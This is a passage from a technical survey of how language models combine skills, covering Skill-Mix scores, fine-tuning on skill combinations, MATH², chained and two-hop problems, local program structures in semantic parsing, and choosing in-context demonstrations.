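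GPT-4's scores fall faster as skills are added than they would if it succeeded or failed at each skill independently. Given its 94% on pairs, independence would imply a score between 54% and 83% with six skills, depending on how correlated its three attempts are, but it scored 29%. The length limit doesn't explain the gap, since it allows one sentence for two skills and five sentences for six. Fitting a skill into a text apparently gets harder as the number of other skills grows.

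### Could GPT-4 have copied its answers?

Yu and colleagues argue that GPT-4 cannot have seen all the combinations it handled. Let p_s be the average frequency of a skill in the training text, p_t the average frequency of a topic, and L the number of sentences. If skills and topics occur independently, each combination of k skills and a topic appears on average p_s^k · p_t · L times. Yu and colleagues used RedPajama, a public collection of training text, to estimate that p_s is at most 0.0144, p_t at most 0.0022 and L at most 5 × 10¹⁰. Each combination would then appear on average at most about 4.7 times for four skills, 0.07 times for five and 0.001 times for six.

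With four skills, the training text could contain every combination, so the argument gives no evidence that GPT-4's successes are new. With five, at most 7% of combinations appear in the text, but GPT-4 got full marks on 12% in the strict version. Even if it copied an answer wherever one existed, about two fifths of its successes would be new. With six, at most 0.1% of combinations appear and GPT-4 succeeded on 8%, so nearly all its successes would be new.

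The margin at five skills is small. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, and the margin would disappear if the collection were 1.8 times as large as estimated. The margin at six skills could hold even if the collection were 80 times as large, but there were only 100 draws for each k. Only about 32 in 100 draws of six skills avoid all 17 common ones, so 8% probably means two or three texts. The calculation also assumes that skills occur independently, which Yu and colleagues checked only for pairs. Still, it is hard to see how a model could reach these scores mainly by storing whole answers.

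### Graders, and skills that merely sit side by side

The scores depend heavily on the grader. When Llama 2 70B graded instead of GPT-4, GPT-4's score with five skills rose from 36% to 63%, and Llama 2 70B's own score on pairs rose from 28% to 90%. Llama 2 70B also favoured the smaller Llama models, and Yu and colleagues noticed a similar but weaker bias among GPT models. Human grading would not resolve this, because five researchers who graded a sample disagreed with one another by more than their average differed from GPT-4's grade. The finding that scores fall as k grows is fairly reliable, because it generally holds under either grader. The counting argument at five skills is less secure, because it compares 12% with 7%, and a slightly harsher grader could close that gap.

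A more basic objection is that the skills in a text may have little to do with each other. The grader awards a separate point for each skill, and the length limit only forces one sentence to contain two of them. In one sample answer about sewing, the model compares stitches to notes in a symphony, then changes the subject to ask about birdsong. It earns one point for the metaphor and another for the red herring. The birdsong does continue the musical theme, but either device would still work without the other. In the locker problem, by contrast, a solver must find the 6 before working out the size of Timothy's locker.

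Skill-Mix therefore measures how well a model can satisfy several demands in one short text. This is not easy, since the researchers themselves needed over seven minutes on average for an item with four skills. But Skill-Mix only weakly tests whether a model can use one skill's output as another skill's input.

### Teaching smaller models to combine skills

Smaller models may do badly on Skill-Mix because they lack the skills or because they can't combine them. Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) separated these explanations in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* by fine-tuning two small models, or training them further on a small dataset. GPT-4 wrote the training texts, and the researchers kept the 13,957 that earned full marks. Of these, 4,077 illustrated one skill, 6,277 two and 3,603 three.

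The texts with two or three skills used only 53 literary and rhetorical skills. The other 48, in areas such as logic, common sense and reasoning about other people's minds, appeared only in the single-skill texts. The researchers could then test the models on combinations of these 48 skills, which the fine-tuning data never combined.

| Full marks on held-out skills | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
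|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, before fine-tuning | 28% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| after single-skill texts only | 43% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| after texts with one to three skills | 78% | 37% | 9% | 2% |
| Mistral 7B, before fine-tuning | 48% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| after single-skill texts only | 64% | 20% | 5% | 4% |
| after texts with one to three skills | 86% | 49% | 26% | 13% |

The single-skill texts act as a control. They raised Llama's score on single held-out skills from 46% to 87%, but its score on groups of three only from 4% to 5%. Llama's later rise to 37% must therefore come mostly from training on combined skills. For Mistral, improvement on single skills explains more of the gain.

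Both models also improved at combining four and five skills, although no training text had more than three. Even models trained on texts with at most two skills got better at combining three, with Llama reaching 25% and Mistral 37%. Training on texts with more skills also produced more improvement per example. On a test with all 101 skills, Llama scored 11% on groups of four after training on 8,000 texts, about 2,000 of which had three skills, but only 1% after training on about 10,000 texts with one or two.

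Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models learned a "meta-skill" of combining skills. Because GPT-4 had both written the training texts and graded the results, they had Claude 3 Opus grade the results again. Claude gave higher marks, but both graders found improvement. On combinations of three skills drawn from all 101, Llama rose from 2% to 33% by GPT-4's grading and from 7% to 57% by Claude's. This makes it unlikely that the gain came only from GPT-4 favoring its own style.

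It is less clear what the meta-skill consists of. The models may have learned to fit several devices into a few sentences, which they couldn't learn from single-skill examples. They had also seen the held-out skills in their original training, where some of these skills may have occurred together. Both models usually scored higher on held-out skills than on the 53 training skills, perhaps because they could already combine logic with common sense. The result also falls outside Arora and Goyal's theory, which doesn't cover combinations larger than those in the training texts, so it supports the general idea of recombination more than their mathematics.

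Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis*, found a similar jump outside Skill-Mix. When they added 500 two-skill examples to 4,000 single-skill ones, a model's score on WildBench, a set of demanding user requests, rose from −22.75 to 23.91. They combined related skills because random combinations can produce incoherent instructions. But WildBench doesn't record which skills a request needs, so the two-skill examples may have helped just because they were better examples.

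### Mathematics questions built from two skills

Mathematics allows a stricter test because a wrong step usually makes the answer wrong. In *AI-Assisted Generation of Difficult Math Questions*, Shah, Yu and colleagues (2024) started from 114 skill names that a language model had extracted from MATH, a standard set of high-school competition problems. They drew random pairs of skills from different areas, had language models write questions that needed both skills, and had graduate students check and improve the questions. The final set, MATH², has 210 questions.

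One problem written by a model is to find the smallest positive whole number n such that n³ − n is divisible by 9 and by 10 and the digits of n add up to a prime. Since n³ − n is the product of n − 1, n and n + 1, and only one of these can be a multiple of 3, that one must be a multiple of 9. So n leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 8 when divided by 9. The sum of its digits leaves the same remainder, and the smallest prime with one of these remainders is 17. No number below 89 has digits that add up to 17 or more, and 88 × 89 × 90 is divisible by 90, so the answer is 89. Here the skills interact, because the divisibility condition determines which digit sums are possible.

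Shah and colleagues noticed that a model's score on MATH² was close to the square of its score on MATH. They explain this with the product rule. If the MATH score X is the model's average success rate over all the skills, and each MATH² question needs two skills drawn at random, the product of the two success rates averages about X².

The scores of 25 models fit the relation. The predictions are off by 2 percentage points on average, and by less than 3 points for 21 of the models. GPT-4o scored 77.5% on MATH, which predicts 60.1% on MATH², and its actual score was 60.3%. The largest miss is for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model that scored 63.4% against a prediction of 52.9%. With only 210 questions, chance alone would produce misses of 3 or 4 points.

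The fit is weaker evidence than it looks. For ten of the models, the predicted score is below 10%, so it could not have been too high by more than 10 percentage points. More importantly, the graduate students influenced how hard the questions were. They edited 130 of the 210, sometimes to make them harder, and often picked questions that the models had got wrong. Nothing in this process ties the difficulty to the square of the MATH score, so the match could be partly luck.

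Taken at face value, the relation implies that combining two skills adds no difficulty beyond that of the skills themselves. But Shah and colleagues used a model's overall MATH score in place of its success on each skill, and many MATH problems already require more than one skill. When a model fails a MATH² question, one can't tell from the scores whether it lacked a skill or failed to combine two that it had.

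### When one answer feeds the next question

Hosseini and colleagues directly measured how well models solve the separate parts of their chained school problems. Most models solved fewer chained problems than the product rule predicts, but the shortfall varied widely between models that scored similarly on single questions. It was 2 to 12 times as large for cheaper models as for more expensive models in the same families, even though GPT-4o mini nearly matched GPT-4o on ordinary school problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which specializes in mathematics, solved over 80% of the competition problems in MATH but fewer than 60% of the chained school problems.

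Hosseini and colleagues put one question before another. When the second didn't depend on the first, the models answered it about as well as when it stood alone. When it did, they did worse, even counting only the cases where they had got the first answer right. The extra text alone therefore can't explain the failures on the second question. They may be partly because the second question contains an X where the models are used to seeing a number.

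Training on single questions didn't reliably help with chained ones. When the researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2 27B on school problems, its scores on both types rose for the first 100 training steps. After that, the single-question score kept rising while the chained score fell. Having models write their solutions as code generally improved the chained scores, especially for small models. In code, the first answer goes into a named variable, which makes it easier to reuse.

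Press and colleagues had described a similar failure in 2022 and named it the compositionality gap. They asked GPT-3 models questions that require two facts in sequence. Among the questions where a model answers correctly about each fact separately, the gap is the share it gets wrong when the facts are combined. Unlike the product rule, this measure compares each combined question with its own parts, so it doesn't matter if some questions are harder than others. The gap did not shrink as the GPT-3 models got larger.

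Khandelwal and Pavlick repeated the measurement on newer models, with tasks such as finding the birth year of a book's author or adding 100 to a number and doubling the result. For Llama 3, the gap fell from 72% in the smallest model to 39% in the largest, though nearly all of the improvement came before the 70-billion-parameter model. Their prompts give ten input-output examples without explaining the task, so models may sometimes fail because they don't infer what the task is. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) cites other studies in which models tend to fail at the second step, which fits what Hosseini and colleagues saw in chained problems.

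Even a model that combines facts perfectly can show a gap if it makes random slips. Suppose it has a 90% chance of getting each step right on every item. Among the items where it got both steps right separately, it would get 19% of the combined questions wrong, because it has to do both steps again.

### Have newer models closed the gaps?

Developers have since replaced most of the models in these experiments, so the scores from 2023 and 2024 are mainly of historical interest. On two-step problems, the gap has narrowed for models that reason at length before answering. Khandelwal and Pavlick measured a compositionality gap of 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025. Random slips at 90% accuracy would produce about the same gap as o4-mini's. DeepSeek's reasoning model improved less, from 41% to 31%. On MATH², o1-preview scored 76%, compared with the 73% predicted by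 squaring its MATH score. The four small reasoning models that Shah and colleagues tested ranged from just below the prediction to well above it.

Models still struggled with longer chains in 2025. *R-Horizon* (2025) links problems by a simple sum. If the answer to one problem is 6 and the next problem needs the number 20, the prompt tells the model to add 14 to its previous answer. A chain counts as solved only if the model gets every problem right. On problems from AIME 2025, an American high-school contest, DeepSeek-R1 solved 87.3% of single problems but only 24.6% of chains of five, where the product rule predicts about 51%. Qwen3-235B-Thinking fell from 92.3% to 29.2%, against a prediction of 67%. But on the 2024 contest, the same Qwen model scored 69.2% on chains of five, close to the predicted 72%. Its single-problem scores for the two years were almost equal, so they could not have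 been used to predict this difference.

Most errors in these chains were ordinary mistakes in solving a problem. Mistakes in carrying an answer over to the next problem stayed rare, and models often stopped before the end of the chain. In the chained school problems, by contrast, the link itself seemed to cause difficulty.

Models may fail on combinations partly because they reason less about each task. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) reports that several open models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 make substantially more errors when a prompt contains several tasks, even tasks they solve reliably one at a time. They also write much less reasoning for each task than when it stands alone, although there is plenty of room for more. Their reasoning shrinks by about the same proportion for every task, so tasks that need long solutions are affected most. A model that fails this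 way has the skills and may well be able to combine them, but it doesn't reason enough about each task.

*h1* (2025) offers another explanation: long chains need skills that single problems never exercise, such as keeping track of intermediate values. A model that solves each step 99% of the time should complete about 90% of ten-step chains. If it also has a 5% chance of losing track at each step, it completes only about 54%. On this view, a model can fall short of the product rule because the researchers left a skill off their list, not because it is generally unable to combine skills.

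The headline figures from Wang and colleagues' milestone experiment also overstate the number of pure failures to combine skills. The researchers took 18 problems that they had judged, on inspection, to be genuine failures of one model, and gave them to another, Qwen3-8B, along with the answers to all the milestones. Qwen3-8B solved 16 of them at least once in eight attempts. But on one problem, it failed all eight attempts even with the answers to both milestones, each of which it had solved every time when given separately. With the same help, gpt-oss-20b solved that problem in six of eight attempts, so the milestone answers were enough to solve it.

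In November 2026, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab still described language models as unreliable at solving unfamiliar problems by combining familiar ones, in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*. They propose moving much of the combining from the model to its harness, the program that runs it. For instance, to count the spam messages in a very long file, the model can write code that splits the file, sends each piece to a fresh copy of the model for labelling, and counts the spam labels. Each copy then has only a short, familiar task.

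After training on short tasks, a model with a harness could handle versions 2 to 64 times as long, while the same model without one improved less. The model with the harness also transferred better between subjects, for example from sorting documents by writing style to sorting mathematics problems. The model still has to choose a suitable way to split the problem, which is a large part of composition. But ordinary code passes along and joins the results, so these successes are weaker evidence that the network itself can combine skills.

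## Are skills local structures, and do missing ones explain failure?

Average scores on combined problems don't explain why a model handles one new combination of skills and fails on another. For semantic parsing, Bogin and colleagues propose that a test problem is hard when its program connects neighboring operations in a way that no training program did, even if the training data contained each of those operations.

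### Local structures in a small program

This program counts black dogs. It is written in the language of COVR, a set of computer-generated questions about animals:

`count(filter(black, find(dog)))`

In tree form, each operation sits above its arguments. `count` is the parent of `filter`, which has two children, `black` and `find`, and `find` has one child, `dog`. Bogin and colleagues add a start node above `count` and a sibling link between neighboring children of a parent, here `black` and `find`. A local structure is a connected group of two to four nodes with one of a few fixed shapes.

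| Shape | Structures in this program |
|---|---|
| Parent and child | start–count, count–filter, filter–black, filter–find, find–dog |
| Two neighboring siblings | black–find |
| Grandparent, parent and child | start–count–filter, count–filter–black, count–filter–find, filter–find–dog |
| Parent and two neighboring children | filter with black and find |
| Three siblings in a row | none |

That makes six structures with two nodes and five with three. The group black–find–dog is also connected, but its shape is not on the list.

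`count` and `find` are grandparent and grandchild with no direct link, so they belong to a local structure only together with `filter`. If the pair counted by itself, it would be the same pair in a program where `with_relation` stood between them, although both operations would have a different neighbor. Excluding the pair also affects what the rule predicts. Suppose the training programs include `filter` under `count` and `find` under `filter`, but never all three in one parent-to-child chain. Because `count` and `find` don't count as a pair, every two-node structure is familiar and only the three-node structure is new. A rule based on two nodes therefore predicts success, while a rule based on three predicts difficulty.

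Bogin and colleagues also expect a missing structure to matter less if the training data contain one of the same shape that differs in only one label, and the two labels occur in similar surroundings. In their example, `exists` and `most` both occur under `or` and `and`, so their parents overlap completely. Two operations occur directly beneath at least one of them, but only one occurs beneath both, so their children overlap by half. Averaging the two overlaps gives a similarity of 0.75.

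A program is as easy as its least familiar structure:

easiness = min over structures s in the test program of [ max over training structures t of sim(s, t) ]

If no training program has `exists` under `or` but some have `most` there, the missing structure scores at least 0.75, and so does a program whose other structures are all familiar. If the training data contain nothing similar to the missing structure, the program scores 0.

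### Predicting which problems models fail

To test the rule, Bogin and colleagues fine-tuned four small models, two sizes each of T5 and BART, on many training/test splits of their data. For most datasets, they replaced names and numbers with placeholders and put all programs with the same template in the same set. For COVR, they withheld chosen pairs of grammar rules from training, such as the pair that puts `exists` directly under `and`.

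The four models either all succeeded or all failed on 75–87% of the test problems, depending on the dataset. If each model's errors had fallen at random, the figure would have been 16–57%. Difficulty therefore seems to depend mostly on the problem and the training data, although four Transformers with similar training could also share weaknesses.

The next table shows how well several rules separate the problems that most of the models solved from those that most failed. Each figure is the chance, in percent, that the rule scores a randomly chosen solved problem as easier than a randomly chosen failed one, so guessing gives 50. Overnight contains database questions like the one about Kobe Bryant, in both computer-generated and human-reworded versions. Schema2QA has computer-generated questions about people, and ATIS has real questions about flights.

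| Rule | COVR | Overnight, generated | Overnight, reworded | Schema2QA | ATIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structures of two nodes | 93.3 | 84.6 | 67.9 | 78.9 | 75.8 |
| Up to three nodes | 93.1 | 91.0 | 74.8 | 81.6 | 78.7 |
| Up to four nodes | 92.1 | 88.0 | 78.4 | 79.9 | 81.4 |
| Neighbors in the written program | 88.5 | 58.2 | 52.4 | 69.7 | 69.9 |
| Program length | 49.7 | 45.9 | 55.3 | 43.4 | 47.4 |

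Length does not predict difficulty here. The fourth rule is a more plausible alternative, because the models write programs as a flat string of symbols and are not given the tree. Neighboring symbols in the string predict difficulty fairly well in COVR, but in Overnight they do much worse than neighbors in the tree. Parent–child links matter more than sibling links. Removing parent–child links lowers the two-node score on COVR from 93 to 77, while removing sibling links lowers it only to 92.

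COVR is a favorable case for the theory because its test programs contain withheld pairs of rules, and such pairs often produce neighboring operations. The reworded Overnight questions are a less favorable case. The best score on them is 78, partly because the rule is based only on the program, not on the question's wording. People can phrase a question ambiguously or use words that the model has not learned to match to an operation.

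Bogin and colleagues also checked where the models went wrong. One COVR program needs `exists` under `or`, a pair missing from training. All four models wrote the program correctly up to that point, and then each wrote something other than `exists`. When models failed on COVR programs with an unseen pair, their first error was at the second symbol of such a pair 76.5% of the time. In the other datasets the figure was 28–45%, so the first error usually came somewhere else.

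These results are correlations, and programs with unusual structures might be hard for some other reason. The best evidence that missing structures cause failures comes from an experiment that removed them. Bogin and colleagues picked a parent–child pair and moved every program containing it or a similar pair into the test set. Average accuracy was 20% on COVR and 8% on Overnight, compared with 95% and 54% when they split the templates at random. When they left about half of the similar pairs in the training data, accuracy was 93% and 39%. So on COVR, at least, a missing pair did little harm as long as the training data included similar ones. The results varied widely between pairs, however, and accuracy stayed high without some of them.

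### Training sets that cover more structures

If missing structures cause failures, a training set that covers more structures should help. Bogin and colleagues built such sets by repeatedly picking a structure the set still lacked and adding a random example that contained it. In almost every comparison, models trained on these sets did at least as well as models trained on random sets of the same size when tested on programs whose templates were absent from training.

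Gupta, Singh and Gardner (2022), in *Structurally Diverse Sampling for Sample-Efficient Training and Comprehensive Evaluation*, asked how large the structures should be. Their 100,000 COVR examples have 29,141 program templates but only 298 two-node structures. If a model needed to learn only those structures, a few hundred well-chosen examples could prepare it for tens of thousands of templates. But training sets chosen for two-node variety often did worse than random ones when the test problems came from the same distribution as the training pool. Sets chosen for variety in subtrees of up to four nodes were the most reliable. On new templates, structurally varied sets needed about half as many examples as random ones to reach the same accuracy in four of the five datasets.

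This gain has two possible causes. The varied sets contain more of the rare structures, as the theory requires. They also have weaker accidental correlations between structures. In a random sample, two structures may nearly always occur together, so a model can learn to produce them as one block. Gupta and colleagues found that sets with weaker correlations tended to give higher accuracy. But the sampling method changes both coverage and correlation, so its success doesn't show how much each contributes.

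They also suggested using the method to choose demonstrations for a prompt, which researchers have since tried.

### An operation with its connections

If skills were functions, as He and colleagues define them, a model that had learned `or` and `exists` could put one inside the other wherever the types fit. The models that Bogin and colleagues tested often couldn't. They had learned something closer to an operation together with its usual neighbors, and they could extend it to a new neighbor mainly when that neighbor behaved like a familiar one. On this view, composition works largely by substitution. Similarly, Lubana and colleagues' model could treat "lawyers walk" as valid because its training data included tall lawyers and tall men walking.

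Later work suggests that a model's success on a structure depends on more than whether it has seen that structure. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, found that a small Transformer's success on a new combination depended on how many training examples showed that two fragments were interchangeable, and one was rarely enough. Wold, Charpentier and Simon (2025), in *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy*, found that accuracy on new combinations rises with the entropy of the parts in the training data, which is higher when the parts are more evenly spread. A structure that occurs once in a large training set may be almost as hard as one that never occurs.

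A missing structure may also matter less if the model doesn't have to produce the whole program at once. *Compositional-ARC* (2025) cites a study in which language models did well on new combinations in two semantic parsing tests, CFQ and COGS, when prompted to break each question into parts and solve them in order. A model working this way could first translate "there is a dog" separately, as `exists(find(dog))`, and then copy the result under `or`. The pair or–exists would still be new, but the model would no longer have to derive `exists` right after writing `or`.

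### When related facts never appear together

In another theory, "local" describes training data instead of programs. Two facts are local to each other in this sense if they tend to appear in the same document, regardless of the structure of the problem that needs them. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) uses this idea to explain why writing out intermediate steps helps a model even though the steps add no new information about the world. Its example is a question about the climate of France's capital. Encyclopedia pages about France name Paris, and pages about Paris describe its climate, but few pages connect France directly with the climate of Paris.

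The simplest case is a chain A–B–C in which A affects C only through B. Suppose each variable is 0 or 1, both values are equally common, and each variable matches the one before it 90% of the time. If A is 1, the probability that C is 1 is

P(C=1 | A=1) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

The first term covers the cases where B is also 1, and the second those where B is 0 and C differs from it. Suppose a model has seen many examples of A with B and of B with C, but none of A with C. If it falls back on how common C is overall, it answers 0.5, which is off by 0.32. If it first generates a value for B and then predicts C from that value, it uses two relationships it has learned, and the average of many such predictions approaches 0.82.

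Prystawski and colleagues prove a version of this for chains of any length. Their training objective rewards fitting the data but also pulls every prediction towards a uniform guess. For neighboring variables, the best possible predictor under this objective mixes the true probability, with weight λ, and the uniform guess, with weight 1 − λ. For variables that never appear together, it guesses uniformly, because only the pull towards uniform remains. In the chain above, λ = 0.8 turns each 0.9 into 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. Going through B then gives 0.82² + 0.18² ≈ 0.70, which is 0.12 below the true value, while the direct guess of 0.5 is 0.32 below it.

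If every link has the same λ, going through n links leaves a fraction 1 − λⁿ of the direct guess's error. That is 36% for two links at λ = 0.8, but 89% for ten. Under the proof's assumptions, intermediate steps always reduce the average error, but they help much less on long chains unless λ is very close to 1. One assumption is that the model has learned to guess uniformly about pairs it has never seen. Real Transformers tended to match each variable's overall frequencies instead, and Prystawski and colleagues don't explain why.

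They tested the idea on networks of 100 variables, where each variable depends directly on only a few others. For each of ten networks, they trained a small Transformer on a million samples and kept 25 pairs of strongly related variables from appearing together. In one condition, each sample showed only variables that were close together in the network. In a second, the groups of variables came from the layout of a different network, so the variables in a sample usually had little to do with one another. In a third, each sample showed nearly all the variables.

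Intermediate steps clearly improved predictions about the withheld pairs only in the first condition. They helped about equally whether the researchers or the model chose the intermediate variables, but irrelevant variables didn't help. Models in this condition predicted one variable from another almost perfectly without steps when the two had appeared together in training. Local data also made learning faster. With steps, the local model reached its accuracy after about 200 million tokens. A model that saw nearly all the variables in each sample, including the tested pairs, needed about 650 million tokens to match that accuracy without steps.

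The models did better than with a direct guess once the researchers averaged more than three sampled chains of steps. With only one or two, they did worse, because a single unlucky value for an intermediate variable can spoil the answer. *When does Chain-of-Thought Help* (2026) adds that the number of samples needed depends on whether the steps use the same rule. If they do, every step gives evidence about that rule, and the advantage of a chain of thought grows with its length.

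A similar argument applies to arithmetic. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026) considers a model trained only on multiplying single digits, multiplying by 10 and adding. It has never seen a problem like 4 × 23, but it can write out steps of the kinds it has practiced: 4 × 2 = 8, 8 × 10 = 80, 4 × 3 = 12 and 80 + 12 = 92.

### The same test with invented facts

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, built something close to the A–B–C chain in ordinary English. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and then asked where Russ's spouse was born. For 450 families, the training data also included the combined question and its answer. They tested the models on 243 other families.

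When the two facts had been in separate training documents, the models knew both and usually combined them correctly if they could write out the steps. If they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. Their immediate answers were better than chance when both facts had appeared in the same training document or were in the prompt. Balesni and colleagues point out that success after training on both facts in the same document may not be composition, since a document that mentions Russ and then Showing can teach the model to associate the two directly.

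One of their results fits less well. They taught Llama 3 8B only the first fact, for instance that an invented person's favorite programming language is Scala, and relied on what the model already knew about Scala. No document could have connected the invented person with Scala's creator, but when asked who created the person's favorite language, or similar questions, the model still answered about 20% correctly without writing any steps. It knew over 99% of the first facts and about 65% of the second, so the product rule predicts about 64%. The actual score is far below that but well above chance, which shows that a model can sometimes combine facts internally even if they never appeared together.

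Newer models more often combine facts without writing out the steps. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports that Gemini 3 Pro, without writing any steps, correctly answered 60% of questions that combine two real facts and 34% of those that combine three. Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7% correctly. One two-fact question is which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death. He died at 86, so the answer is radon.

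With real facts, it is hard to rule out that the model has seen the first and last items together. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore leave out questions where the two might have appeared in the same training text. It seems unlikely, though, that many documents discuss both Tesla's death and radon. The locality of training data still explains why written steps help, but it doesn't set a fixed limit on what a model can do without them.

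Writing out the intermediate step may not help when a program contains a local structure that was missing from training. In the A–B–C chain, both links appeared in training, and a written step lets the model use them one after the other. If `exists` never appeared under `or`, the link itself is missing, and there is no intermediate step to write down because the program already spells out every operation.

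### Learning a task from text that reuses its parts

The theories so far concern what a model learned in training. Hahn and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction*, ask why a model can also pick up a new task from a few demonstrations in a prompt. (This is Navin Goyal, not the Goyal who developed the skill graph with Arora.) They argue that it can because writers build texts by applying the same operations to different things. A list of countries and capitals, for example, repeats the operation "capital of". A model that predicts such text well has to recognize which operation is being repeated, and it can do the same with the demonstrations in a prompt.

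They describe training text with a grammar that builds each document as a tree of operations. The description length D of a task is the number of nodes the grammar needs to express it. A second quantity, Rₙ, measures how much more it costs to repeat an operation on n different objects than to use it once. For a predictor that has learned the distribution of the training text perfectly, they prove that the total number of errors on prompts with 0, 1, 2 and so on up to n − 1 demonstrations is, on average, at most proportional to

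Rₙ + D

The proof resembles an argument about data compression. The grammar generates any tree of D nodes with probability at least e^(−ρD), for some constant ρ. The predictor therefore assigns a non-negligible probability to the prompt repeating the task in question, which limits its total surprise over the answers, measured as log(1/probability), to about ρ(Rₙ + D). Whenever it picks a wrong answer, it gave the right one a probability of at most ½, which adds at least log 2 to the total. It can therefore make at most about ρ(Rₙ + D) / log 2 errors. With ρ = 2, Rₙ = 1 and D = 2, and ignoring the other constants, that is at most 8 errors, so over 100 prompts it would be right at least 92% of the time.

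The bound implies that tasks built from fewer familiar operations need fewer demonstrations. Repetition in the training text also matters, because if the grammar has a simple way to repeat an operation, Rₙ stays small and the error rate shrinks towards zero as demonstrations accumulate. The theorem gives no guarantee if the grammar lacks this.

A second theorem covers tasks that apply one function to the result of another. If the demonstrations show the intermediate result before the answer, the bound on errors at each step depends on the description length of only one function, averaged over possible choices of the other. If they show only the answer, or put the intermediate result after it, the bound depends on the description length of the whole combination. The guaranteed improvement is modest, because errors at the two steps may fall on different problems and add up. In the paper's experiments,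 the overall error was closer to that of the harder step.

Hahn and Goyal trained small Transformers on artificial text about 30 objects and 10 functions that turn one object into another. Models trained entirely on input-output pairs, much like those in a prompt, learned only to apply a single function. Models trained on text from short random programs with loops and variables did better than chance on every group of tasks. Removing either the loops or the variables from those programs eliminated in-context learning, as the theory predicts.

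They also never put two particular functions in the same training program. On many tasks that needed both, the models did almost as well as with other pairs. But even the largest model failed when it had to use one function's output as the other's input without writing it down. When the demonstrations showed that intermediate output first, even the smallest model succeeded. This agrees with what Balesni and colleagues later found for separately learned facts, although here the models learned functions and got the task from a prompt.

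The theory is harder to apply to real language models, because its guarantees assume a perfect predictor with unlimited data and nobody knows the description length of a real task. As Hahn and Goyal note, converting dollars to renminbi might be one operation in the grammar of ordinary text, or it might be multiplication combined with a change of symbol. The number of demonstrations the theory predicts a model will need depends on which it is.

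Real models also don't always infer the operation behind a prompt. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models prompts in which copying a nearby demonstration and following the rule led to different answers. About a third of the models preferred the copied answer, and most of the others preferred the one that followed the rule. A correct answer after several demonstrations may therefore come from copying one of them. Further training on artificial documents containing definitions of word endings and questions about them shifted models towards the rule, which supports Hahn and Goyal's view that in-context learning depends on how the training text is built.

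## Does choosing demonstrations by skill help in semantic parsing?

If a model picks up operations from the demonstrations in its prompt, its accuracy should depend on which operations they contain. Semantic parsing is a good test of this because the correct program shows which operations a question needs. Choosing demonstrations by skill usually raises accuracy in semantic parsing, but it is harder to tell whether the model combines skills from several demonstrations or finds the whole combination in one of them.

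### The standard experiment

Researchers freeze the model's parameters and fix an example bank B of solved problems. For each test question x, a selection rule R picks a few examples, and the model gets the prompt

R(x, B), followed by x.

Only R differs between conditions, so any difference in accuracy beyond chance comes from the choice of examples.

The simplest baseline picks examples at random. It shows how much the model gains from seeing any examples at all, including from learning what the programs look like. A stronger baseline picks the examples whose text is most similar to the question. One common measure of similarity, BM25, counts shared words and gives rare words more weight. Another compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.

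Questions with similar wording often share a topic but require different operations. *Integrating Reasoning and Generalization in Text-to-SQL via Self-Enhanced Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined 100 cases in SQL, the standard language for database queries. In about 70, the example chosen for its similar wording used different logic from the query the question needed.

Many studies also include an oracle, a rule that uses the correct program to pick examples. Nobody could use an oracle in practice, but it gives a rough idea of how much selection could improve. It isn't a strict upper limit, because the examples with the most similar programs are not always the most useful.

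### Covering the words but not the structures

*How Do In-Context Examples Affect Compositional Generalization?* (An, Lin and colleagues, 2023) adapted COGS, a set of computer-generated English sentences with formal translations. For instance, "The shark drew a boy" becomes `DRAW(SHARK, BOY, NONE)`, where `NONE` marks an empty slot. Each prompt had ten examples that together contained the words of the test sentence but never the combination being tested. A prompt might include "shark" on its own and the sentence "A girl drew the boy", but no sentence with a shark as its subject.

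One experiment compared OpenAI's davinci model, which has 175 billion parameters, with a fine-tuned GPT2-Large, which has 0.7 billion, on sentences that put a known word in a new role. With examples chosen only to cover the test sentence's words, davinci trailed by 24.2 percentage points. It led by 3.9 points when the examples also shared local structures with the test sentence and its program.

Those two figures come from the easiest of five kinds of new combination. The full results are more mixed.

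| New combination (% correct) | davinci, words covered | davinci, structures too | code-davinci-002, words covered | code-davinci-002, structures too | GPT2-Large, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known word in a new role | 69.4 | 97.5 | 92.2 | 99.8 | 93.6 |
| Known verb in a new sentence pattern | 52.3 | 95.4 | 77.1 | 99.7 | 97.9 |
| Phrase moved from object to subject | 9.4 | 12.3 | 60.8 | 65.3 | 14.0 |
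| Longer chain of clauses | 2.3 | 13.4 | 62.1 | 87.0 | 5.4 |
| Deeper nesting of phrases | 0.2 | 1.4 | 12.3 | 26.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 26.7 | 44.0 | 60.9 | 75.6 | 42.2 |

Structural similarity helped davinci most in the first two rows, where the model only has to put a word into a familiar frame, and much less when the frame was new. This fits the pattern of substitution that Bogin and colleagues' results suggested for fine-tuned models. The more capable code-davinci-002 also gained a lot on longer chains, which repeat a familiar pattern more times than any example does.

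An and colleagues scored each candidate example by comparing its parse tree T′ with the test item's tree T:

Match(T, T′) = w_p · |P(T) ∩ P(T′)| + w_s · |S(T) ∩ (S(T′) − S(C))| − w_c · depth(T′)

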